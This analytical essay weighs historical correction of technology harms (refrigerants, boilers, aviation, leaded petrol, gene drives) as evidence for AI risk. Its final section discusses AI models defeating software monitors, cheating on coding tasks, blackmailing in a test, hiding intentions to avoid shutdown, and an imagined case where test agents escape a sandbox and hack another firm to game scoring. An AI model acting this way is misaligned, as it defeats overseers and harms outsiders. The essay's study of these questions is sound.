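Hart and colleagues put the total TFA deposited from these sources at 335,500 tonnes. By a rough calculation, mixing that evenly through all the world's seawater would give about a quarter of a billionth of a gram per litre, which supports the reassuring view of the oceans. Lakes without an outlet and groundwater are more worrying, because TFA can build up there and nobody has a practical way to remove it on a large scale. If the toxicologists are wrong, the harm will be very hard to reverse.

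HFOs and their chlorine-containing relatives, HCFOs, have even brought back a trace of the original problem. EFCTC's *Recent paper on reaction of HFOs and HCFOs with ozone* discusses laboratory findings that they react with ozone to produce tiny amounts of HFC-23 and CFC-13, a gas that the Montreal Protocol bans. EFCTC calls the climate effect insignificant. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the quantities make the claim plausible. Even counting the HFC-23 that forms from it, one widely used HFO warms the climate only about 11 times as much per tonne as carbon dioxide.

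Freon replaced local poisonings and fires with a global danger, and probably did more harm than it prevented until governments phased it out. Later substitutions cut damage to ozone to almost nothing, and then warming per tonne, but increased the amount of TFA. On present evidence, each of these changes reduced total harm, though that judgement could change if TFA proves more toxic than it seems.

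The chain therefore supports the non-recurrence argument about each particular harm, but not the stronger claim that people had removed the tendency to produce new ones. Each time, manufacturers chose a gas that fixed the known problem, sold it in enormous quantities, and paid nothing for the harm it did after it leaked. Still, chemists did learn from experience, and they were studying TFA long before HFOs became common. Pessimists can't infer from the chain that every remedy is as harmful as the problem it fixes.

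The sequence was also avoidable. Since the 1990s, many household refrigerators have used isobutane, which does no damage to ozone, warms the climate very little and forms no TFA. Isobutane is flammable, like some of the gases that Freon replaced, and flammability was one cause of the original accidents. Manufacturers keep isobutane from doing much harm by sealing less than about 100 grams of it into each refrigerator.

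### Mokyr's case for repair

Mokyr accepts most of this history and is still an optimist. He calls harmful surprises "bite-back", after Tenner's book, and thinks people usually improve or replace the technology responsible. He writes that this has worked "more often than not", though he gives no count to support this, and that the answer to bite-back is more technological progress.

He also attaches several conditions. A polluter has no incentive to pay for a remedy when the harm is spread over a large population, so regulators or courts have to compel it. Global harms are harder to repair than local ones because governments must cooperate. A remedy may have side effects that need their own remedy. In a contest with insects, bacteria or criminals, no repair is final because the opponent adapts.

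CFCs fit the first condition but are an exception to the second, since governments did cooperate. They fit less well with Mokyr's belief that today's problems are more likely to have a technological solution than a political one. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, gave up around 1980 when new American restrictions seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as governments moved towards a treaty. Its chemists could have continued the search, but the company had little reason to pay for it until it expected to have to stop selling CFCs.

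## How harms have been corrected and when correction fails

Chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, other scientists found the damage, companies changed their products, and a treaty spread the change to every country. Defenders of the trend argument can say that societies do something like this with one technology after another. People notice a harm, trace its cause, change the design or the rules, and spread the change. Each round of this correction loop removes some of the remaining harm, so harm per use keeps falling. This argument is much better than extending a falling line on a graph, because it explains why the line has fallen. Steam boilers and airliners are two of the best examples of the loop.

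### Exploding boilers

In the early nineteenth century, steamboat boilers on the Mississippi and its tributaries often blew up, usually at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the yearly explosions and deaths by the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table adds up their yearly estimates for three periods.

| Period | Billions of person-miles | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
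|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.45 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1848–1852 | 8.5 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1856–1860 | 13.7 | 25 | 402 | 1.8 | 29 |

Between the first period and the last, steamboat explosions per mile fell by 95 per cent and deaths per mile by 85 per cent. But travel grew thirtyfold, so the number of explosions rose by almost half and deaths more than quadrupled. A prediction in 1829 that steamboats would become safer per mile but kill more people in total would have been correct.

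Steamboat boilers exploded near docks because the pump that fed them water ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

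In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But apart from the version in the institute's journal, they printed only 500 copies of their report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the government circulated long extracts in 1849. Around then, many boats acquired a separate pump that kept working while the boat was docked.

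Congress needed two attempts to write an effective law. An act of 1838 required boat owners to pay inspectors $5 a visit but did not tell the inspectors what to check. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. An act of 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water barely expands when the pressure drops, so a weak boiler tends to leak or crack in this test instead of exploding. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged about 63 per cent below what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. The new pumps and the 1849 report may account for some of the reduction, since they arrived only shortly before the act.

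Boilers on land in Britain exploded more and more often. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 209 deaths for the 1840s and 710 for the 1860s. Better recording explains part of the increase, but deaths also seem to have grown faster than the use of steam power. Correction stalled because hardly anyone traced the causes. Only a coroner could investigate, and only if somebody had died. Juries who knew nothing about engineering almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. At one inquest in 1869, the jurors asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner had no authority to pay for it. Manufacturers in Manchester had set up a private inspection service in 1855, partly to keep the government out, but fewer than half of the steam users they invited joined. From 1882, owners had to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could investigate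 them whether or not anyone had died.

Good rules also took a long time to spread. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with detailed rules for building boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states gradually adopted. According to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), for many decades designers and operators learned mostly from accidents, and catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare.

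### Airliners

Aviation engineers often find and correct harms much faster. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British engineers put another Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the fuselage to simulate the cabin pressure changes of thousands of flights. The fuselage burst at the corner of an opening, where repeated stress had cracked the metal. Other manufacturers used the finding in aircraft that had never had an accident.

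Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated a passenger's risk of being killed each time they board a commercial flight (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*).

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

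The risk fell by a factor of 39 over half a century, or about 7 per cent a year. Passenger numbers grew only roughly tenfold in that time, so total deaths fell too, unlike deaths on the steamboats.

More recent figures are worse in some ways, but they do not show that the trend has ended. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, including 241 in a single Air India crash. *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%* (Попов, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the United Nations aviation agency's count of 387 deaths among 5 billion passengers. That is about 1 death per 13 million passengers, nearly as safe as the average for 2018–2022. Deaths vary so much from year to year (12 in 2017 and 473 in 2018) that Barnett prefers to compare whole decades.

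The overall rate of airline accidents has hardly changed, at 1.31 per million flights over the past ten years and 1.27 over the past five, according to IATA. But IATA counts any accident that does more than $1 million of damage, and it has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder accidents. Fatal accidents have become rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

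People have also announced the end of this trend too early. An old article in FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, declared that safety had stopped improving in 2003, but by Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk in 2008–2017 was about a third of what it was in the previous decade.

These statistics do not prove that the correction loop made flying safer. Barnett mentions collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators as likely causes, but he acknowledged in an earlier MIT News article that his figures don't explain the trend. Differences between countries provide some evidence that it did. The risk in the group of countries with the worst records was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group, although airlines there fly many of the same aircraft, so better aircraft can't be the whole explanation. IATA also found that investigators had properly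 completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. Airlines can't learn from unfinished reports, but poverty could cause both the missing reports and the accidents.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He opposed "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until they have shown it is safe. People discover many dangers only by running into them, so this rule would prevent the learning that makes things safer. A new technology may also prevent harms, and nobody can list in advance all the harms that a ban would leave in place. And money spent guarding against imagined dangers is not available when an unexpected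 one appears. Wildavsky therefore favored resilience, the ability to cope with dangers as they arise, over anticipation, except where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

Steamboats fit his argument. Nobody in 1820 could have written the act of 1852, because nobody knew what it should require. Banning steamboats until somebody knew would have left travellers with stagecoaches, which Langlois and colleagues think were probably much more dangerous.

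The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, in a discussion of nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only when the errors are small and people recognise them quickly. Wildavsky favoured many small and varied trials, which would keep most errors small. New technologies often start this way without anyone planning it. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version is almost always of little practical use. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to transmit a short message and failed after three weeks. A device that barely works usually can't do much damage, but Korzekwa names the first atomic bomb as an important exception to the pattern. This is one of four patterns he describes. He hasn't tested them rigorously, and thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one is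 mostly wrong.

### When the causes of a trend change

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained how a reliable pattern can fail when a government relies on it. In a simple version of his main example, unemployment depends on the difference between actual inflation and the inflation people expected:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people always expect 2 per cent inflation, while the actual rate varies between 1 and 3 per cent. In the records, each extra point of inflation will go with half a point less unemployment. A government might therefore raise inflation to 6 per cent, hoping to cut unemployment to 3 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The equation is still true, but the pattern in the records has disappeared because it depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

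This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to falling rates of harm. If the correction loop produced the decline, that decline supports predictions only about technologies and periods for which the loop still works. For example, a government that dismissed its crash investigators because crashes had become rare would make the same mistake as the government that raised inflation.

A simple model shows how much correction depends on each stage. Suppose that every year people detect half of the remaining problems, trace half of those to a cause, find remedies for half of those they trace, and get half of the remedies adopted. They would then remove 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of the harm per use each year, which is close to the 7 per cent annual reduction in aviation. If they could trace none of the problems, they would remove none of the harm, however well the other stages worked.

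New designs and new conditions also bring new problems. If people remove a share r of the harm each year, and new problems add an amount n, then

harm next year = (1 − r) × harm this year + n

Harm per use eventually levels off at n/r, where n is the new harm per use added in each period and r is the share of existing harm corrected in each period. If harm per use starts at 100, with n at 1 and r at 7 per cent, it falls towards about 14. If r then drops to 1 per cent, it climbs back towards 100, even though new problems arrive no faster than before. A forecaster who extended the early trend would predict that harm would fall almost to zero.

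The loop may handle spoofing less well. In spoofing, someone sends false satellite signals that mislead an aircraft's navigation system. Reported cases rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA. The people who send the signals can adapt to any remedy, as insects and criminals can in Mokyr's examples.

As with the turkey example, someone who uses the Lucas critique against the trend argument has to explain what would end the good record. They have to identify which stage of the loop has changed or explain why a new technology would escape the loop.

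### Five conditions and leaded petrol

The loop works best under five conditions.

1. Early failures are small.
2. Harm appears soon after people start using the technology.
3. People can trace the harm to its cause.
4. People can stop using the technology and undo most of the damage.
5. Someone has both the power and the incentive to act.

This list comes from reasoning about how the loop works, and nobody has tested it on a large sample of technologies, but it fits the cases above. A boiler explosion is sudden, local and obvious, and it leaves wreckage to examine. Progress in Britain was slow mainly because the fifth condition was missing. The people who wanted to investigate lacked the authority or the money.

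Leaded petrol met the conditions very poorly. It went on sale in 1923 because a small amount of a lead compound stops petrol from burning unevenly and making the engine "knock". The loop corrected its first failures, which were small. When workers who made the additive died in 1924, doctors quickly identified the cause, and manufacturers made the factories safer. But those deaths revealed little about what the exhaust would do. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

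Manufacturers suspended sales that May while a government committee studied the question. The committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, found no good reason for a ban, and recommended further research as use increased. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research.

The committee had looked for signs of poisoning in adults after a few years of exposure. The most widespread harm turned out to be to children, because lead impairs brain development. A typical child might lose a few IQ points, too few for a parent or doctor to notice. Researchers could detect the loss only by comparing many children, as the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman did in 1979 after measuring the lead in their milk teeth.

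The harm from leaded gasoline was also hard to trace, because everyone breathed the exhaust, and paint and water pipes contained lead too. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, found lead even in people who lived far from heavy traffic, and concluded that it was a natural part of the body. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these people were contaminated too, and that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

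By then people could not easily stop using leaded petrol, because refineries and engines were designed around it. Stopping would also undo only part of the damage. Blood lead levels fall within months, but children who have lost some cognitive ability don't usually regain it, and lead remains in roadside soil.

Governments always had the power to act, but the companies that knew most about the lead additive in petrol profited from selling it. The incentives shifted in the 1970s, partly because American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so carmakers now needed unleaded petrol. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

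People did correct the harm, but it took 98 years from the first sale, and most of the affected children had grown up by the time the correction reached their country.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general difficulty in controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. A ban in 1925 would have taken a new product from a few companies. By 1970 the United States had more than 100 million motor vehicles, most of which ran on leaded petrol.

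The dilemma is real but easy to overstate. Henderson foresaw the danger of leaded petrol quite well while its use was still easy to stop, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, agrees with Collingridge that the people affected are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most, but describes exceptions. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle.

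None of the past bans that Sandberg reviews worked perfectly. His review suggests that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide. They tend to fail when many people want the technology and can make it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Few people wanted blinding lasers, so the success of the ban on them is weak evidence that governments could have stopped something as popular as the car.

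Collingridge's solution was to prefer technologies that people can change or abandon cheaply, because forecasts will often be wrong. In effect, he recommended protecting the fourth condition from the start. Sandberg suggests developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones. He argues that if people had invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. This is good advice when people know which protection they will need. But in 1923 nobody had invented a cheap test to reveal what small doses of lead do to children, and few people saw a need for one.

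### When the loop improves

The causes of a trend can also change for the better. The Franklin Institute's quarry and the Comet's water tank let engineers study failures without endangering passengers. Engineers can now simulate many failures on a computer before they build anything, and manufacturers put a test airframe through many more simulated flights than any aircraft in service has made. Airlines also search recordings of ordinary flights for near misses, so they can learn without waiting for an accident. FlightGlobal attributes the safety gains of the 1990s to this kind of shift from reacting to accidents to looking for risks in data.

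Better monitoring also helps with slow harms. From 1976 to 1980, an American health survey measured lead in the blood of thousands of people. The levels fell as refineries used less lead in petrol, which was strong evidence that much of the lead came from petrol. A similar survey in the 1930s could have shown that lead was building up.

The Lucas critique therefore applies to pessimists too. Someone who expects another disaster like leaded petrol because the first one happened assumes that people are still as bad at detecting and tracing harm as they were in 1925. In the simple model, if people improve r from 1 to 7 per cent, harm per use falls from 100 towards 14, and a forecaster who relied on the old record would predict far too much harm. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they assume that a loop that works for aircraft will work as well for a technology whose harms are slow, scattered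 or permanent.

### An aircraft part and a gene drive

The five conditions can serve as a checklist for new technologies. The table applies them to a new metal bracket for an airliner's landing gear and to a self-spreading gene drive.

| Condition | New aircraft bracket | Self-spreading gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Early failures are small | Yes: most happen on a test rig, and a crash affects one aircraft | Doubtful: a small release can spread to the whole population |
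| Harm appears soon | Mostly: rigs can produce years of wear in months | Doubtful: effects on other species may take years |
| People can trace the cause | Yes: investigators have wreckage, flight recordings and serial numbers | Partly: they can find the drive's DNA, but ecosystems change for many reasons |
| People can reverse it | Yes: airlines can ground the aircraft and replace the bracket | Doubtful: nobody can recall the insects |
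| Someone has the power and incentive to act | Usually: regulators can ground aircraft, and crashes cost manufacturers sales | Doubtful: insects cross borders, so one country can't withdraw alone |

The bracket passes, but this doesn't mean it is safe. The Boeing 737 MAX also did well on most of the conditions. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor readings made a new control system push its nose down, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the design, if left unchanged, might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people before regulators grounded the fleet. The correction came within months, much faster than for leaded petrol, but those 157 people would have been saved if the FAA had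 grounded the fleet after the first crash.

A gene drive is hard to test on a small scale outdoors because of the way it spreads. An insect normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. If it inherits one copy of a typical drive, the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of the offspring inherit it. In the ideal case, only parents with two ordinary copies of the gene can pass on an ordinary one. If a share q of the gene copies in one generation are ordinary, the share in the next is therefore

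q × q = q²

Suppose scientists release enough insects for the drive to make up 1 per cent of the copies. Then q is 0.99, and after nine generations it is 0.99^512, or about 0.6 per cent. The drive has gone from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, while an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would have stayed at about 1 per cent. Real drives spread more slowly, because they may weaken the insects, some insects may become resistant, and wild populations don't mix perfectly. But in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a drive to wipe out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations.

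Because a gene drive fails the checklist, the good records of boilers and airliners are no reason to expect people to correct a mistake with one in time. This doesn't show that a drive would do serious harm, or that nobody should use one. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children, and losing one species of mosquito might do little damage. But supporters of a drive need other evidence that it is safe, such as cage trials, studies of what eats the mosquitoes, and models of how far the drive would spread.

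Some researchers are also working on gene drives designed to die out after a number of generations, or to spread only if people release large numbers of insects. These would meet the first and fourth conditions much better, because a drive tested in one district could stay there. But people would have to release far more mosquitoes, perhaps repeatedly, to protect the same area.

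## The dispute over artificial intelligence

The most heated arguments from the record of past technologies are now about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect institutions to find and correct AI's harms, as they did with exploding boilers. Others reply that boilers couldn't make plans or copy themselves, so our success with them is weak evidence about machines that can.

### The case for continuity

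Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for continuity between AI and earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and they think people should treat it that way. They expect it to change the economy profoundly over several decades.

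They expect slow change because an invention has to pass through several stages before it affects society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan uses the example of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers build a model into a product, such as an editor that writes computer code. Individuals then start making simple apps with it, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. With electricity, the last stage took decades. Many factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and gained little until they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

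Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so companies and governments have many chances to step in. They also think people can stay safe without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. They would rely on control, which means placing outside limits on what a system can do, for example by restricting its access to other computers and monitoring its actions. They write that this doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, compares the approach to cybersecurity, where people keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses without expecting a final solution.

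Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have surprising side effects, as cars and social media did, and do not predict that there will be few. They note that by September 2025 chatbots had surprised most observers by flattering some users into delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They therefore recommend resilience, the policy Wildavsky favoured, over trying to predict or prevent every harm. Their view is closest to the trend argument, because they expect institutions to keep coping with harms as they appear.

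Recent figures on business use fit their account fairly well. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. (Agents carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, for example by running programs and using websites.) But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

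### Four proposed differences

Scott Alexander, who criticised the argument from coffee, disputes most of this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents soon outperform people at virtually every task. He denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

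*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects so far don't show that AI belongs with past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. This is logically correct. A gene drive, for example, spreads slowly only while few insects carry it. But to put AI in a different reference class, critics still need to identify a property that sets it apart, and they have proposed at least four.

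The most obvious difference between AI agents and earlier technologies is that agents act on their own. A boiler's failures do not depend on what its inspectors look for, but an agent with a goal may find a way around obstacles to that goal, including safeguards. If agents adapt in this way, they belong with Mokyr's examples of insects, bacteria and criminals, which also adapt to efforts to control them.

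People can also copy AI systems at almost no cost. Suppose a company employs 1,200 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule on a given job. About 12 will break it, and the chance that half the employees do is practically zero. If the company instead runs 1,200 identical copies of an agent in identical conditions, there might be a 99 per cent chance that none breaks the rule and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is still 12, but nearly all the danger lies in a rare, large failure. Copying also makes correction easier, because a developer can replace every copy at once, whereas old cars kept burning leaded petrol for years.

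AI also improves quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task the best systems can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a government took two years to write a rule, the length would double six times, to 64 times what it was at the start. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but the government would have studied much weaker systems than the ones its rule covers.

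Finally, AI may help to build its successors, which could speed up progress further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was "nowhere close" to it. That judgement looks weaker now. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

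### Limits inside and outside the machine

Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement, which he considers crucial. They reply that it would not change their conclusion, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Improving a system's design doesn't by itself make a hospital buy it or a court accept its evidence. The two sides disagree most about this premise. If the limits are external and stay that way, people will have time to correct mistakes even when AI improves rapidly. But if AI systems can get past those limits, a good record with electricity is little reassurance about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

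The premise is more convincing for some limits than for others. A clinical trial takes years because patients need time to recover or relapse, and a more intelligent machine would not change that. But several of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as access restrictions and monitoring, are software. A system that is very good at finding flaws in software may be able to defeat them, so improving its design could also weaken the limits on it.

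The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to forecast elections, so those abilities are probably not close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that people can use AI too.

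Later evidence has made the prediction about persuasion harder to believe. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

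The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers a critic who accepts the economic half of the argument but rejects the half about safety. He thinks AI's effects on the economy have so far been normal, but that its unexpected abilities in areas such as hacking and biology could justify restrictions on what companies release. The reply describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and recommends resilience instead, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance is a problem for a forecast that depends on institutions adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. If governments ignored their advice, the prediction could turn out false even if the advice was good.

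Some of the dispute is only about the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, suggests that the word doesn't fit a view in which machines may be able to replace people in much of their work within a few decades. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) raises a more substantial objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, its failures may be harder to correct, because people have to trace a failure to its cause before they can fix it.

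### History in a survey of sceptics

Many writers on AI risk distrust arguments from history. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments for doubting that AI is very dangerous, with a section on those that rely on the past. The computer scientist Peter Bentley expects AI to remain as controllable as "crops, cattle, and pets". Others say that regulation has dealt with the dangers of earlier technologies, or that the world has never ended before. Former Google head Eric Schmidt says that nobody would have refused to invent the telephone because criminals might misuse it.

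Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's main answer is that AI is improving at an unprecedented rate, so the past can't be used to predict its future. But every important technology has been unprecedented in some way, so they need to explain why this difference matters. Their best explanation is that regulation is too slow. They point out that laws have done little to stop hacking, computer viruses and spam.

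But that is also an argument from history. It is a pessimistic induction that uses a narrower, and probably better, reference class than "technology". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also recommend learning from nuclear weapons and from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They can't think of any technology in history that needed fewer safety measures. Food irradiation, which American regulators restricted in 1968 and later judged safe, seems to be one. So they reject induction from the past only when optimists use it. Their stated aim is to expose the flaws in sceptics' arguments, so their survey is more useful as a list of those arguments than as an assessment of them.

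The best argument that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. He expects AI failures that fall short of extinction to come before any that cause it, and expects people to learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this is "not necessarily true", because nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail. Their reply is fair, but that uncertainty is equally a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster.

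### Is the prediction of doom testable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the opposite complaint, that people who predict unprecedented harm have almost no evidence from existing systems. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

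Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution. Nobody who knew only how natural selection works could have predicted that people would love ice cream. They argue that developers similarly can't predict what a trained AI will want once it becomes powerful. In their view, it will probably want something strange, and will kill everyone while pursuing it. Extinction would then be a side effect in the strict sense, since it would be neither the developers' goal nor the AI's.

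Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts all the connections that produce an AI's behaviour. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This difference weakens the analogy with evolution. But upbringing is not completely reliable either, since some people break rules that everyone around them taught them to keep.

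Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including models that cheated on programming tasks and a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are rare and resemble human faults rather than alien ones. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the good point that a selfish human who became vastly more intelligent than everyone else would also be dangerous, so the danger doesn't depend on alien desires.

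Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office. That suspicion is silly partly because so many colleagues have brought in biscuits and so few have poisoned anyone, but there is no such record for machines more powerful than people.

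A short calculation shows how little the friendly behaviour of today's AI may settle. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that training methods like today's would eventually produce a dangerous AI. If they would, there is a 90 per cent chance that the early, weaker systems seem friendly; if they wouldn't, the chance is 99 per cent. After seeing friendly early systems, we should put the chance of danger at

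0.9/(0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

Barnett and colleagues are right that if a theory is compatible with almost any early behaviour, that behaviour does not support the theory, but it does little to refute it either. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, and they would say it should be much lower.

The most important disagreement is about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because they must develop alignment methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide between the two. Cars and aeroplanes became safer through successive versions, and they argue that OpenAI's language models did too, becoming far more obedient as the company found and fixed problems. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, is hard to shut down but can't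 take over the world.

There will probably be a middle stage, but it will help only if its failures resemble the later ones. Testing the Comet in a water tank was informative because it put the same stresses on the fuselage as real flights did. An AI that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suggests that a clever AI would avoid making people nervous so that they don't turn it off.

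### An imagined break-in

The two sides could interpret the same middle-stage failure differently. In an imagined case, a developer is testing a few hundred copies of an agent on difficult programming tasks. The copies should have no contact with one another or with the internet, but a mistake in the set-up leaves a gap. Without being told to, some of them find the gap, exchange messages, and break into another company's computers to learn how the developer scores the test. The other company notices the intrusion, and the developer traces it to its own test, publishes a report, and stops similar tests until it has better controls.

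The agents' motive is plausible. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. One of their examples is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### Two readings

Someone who believes the trend argument would see this case as an example of the correction loop. The failure is far smaller than the catastrophes critics fear, and people notice it, trace it, and stop while they look for a remedy.

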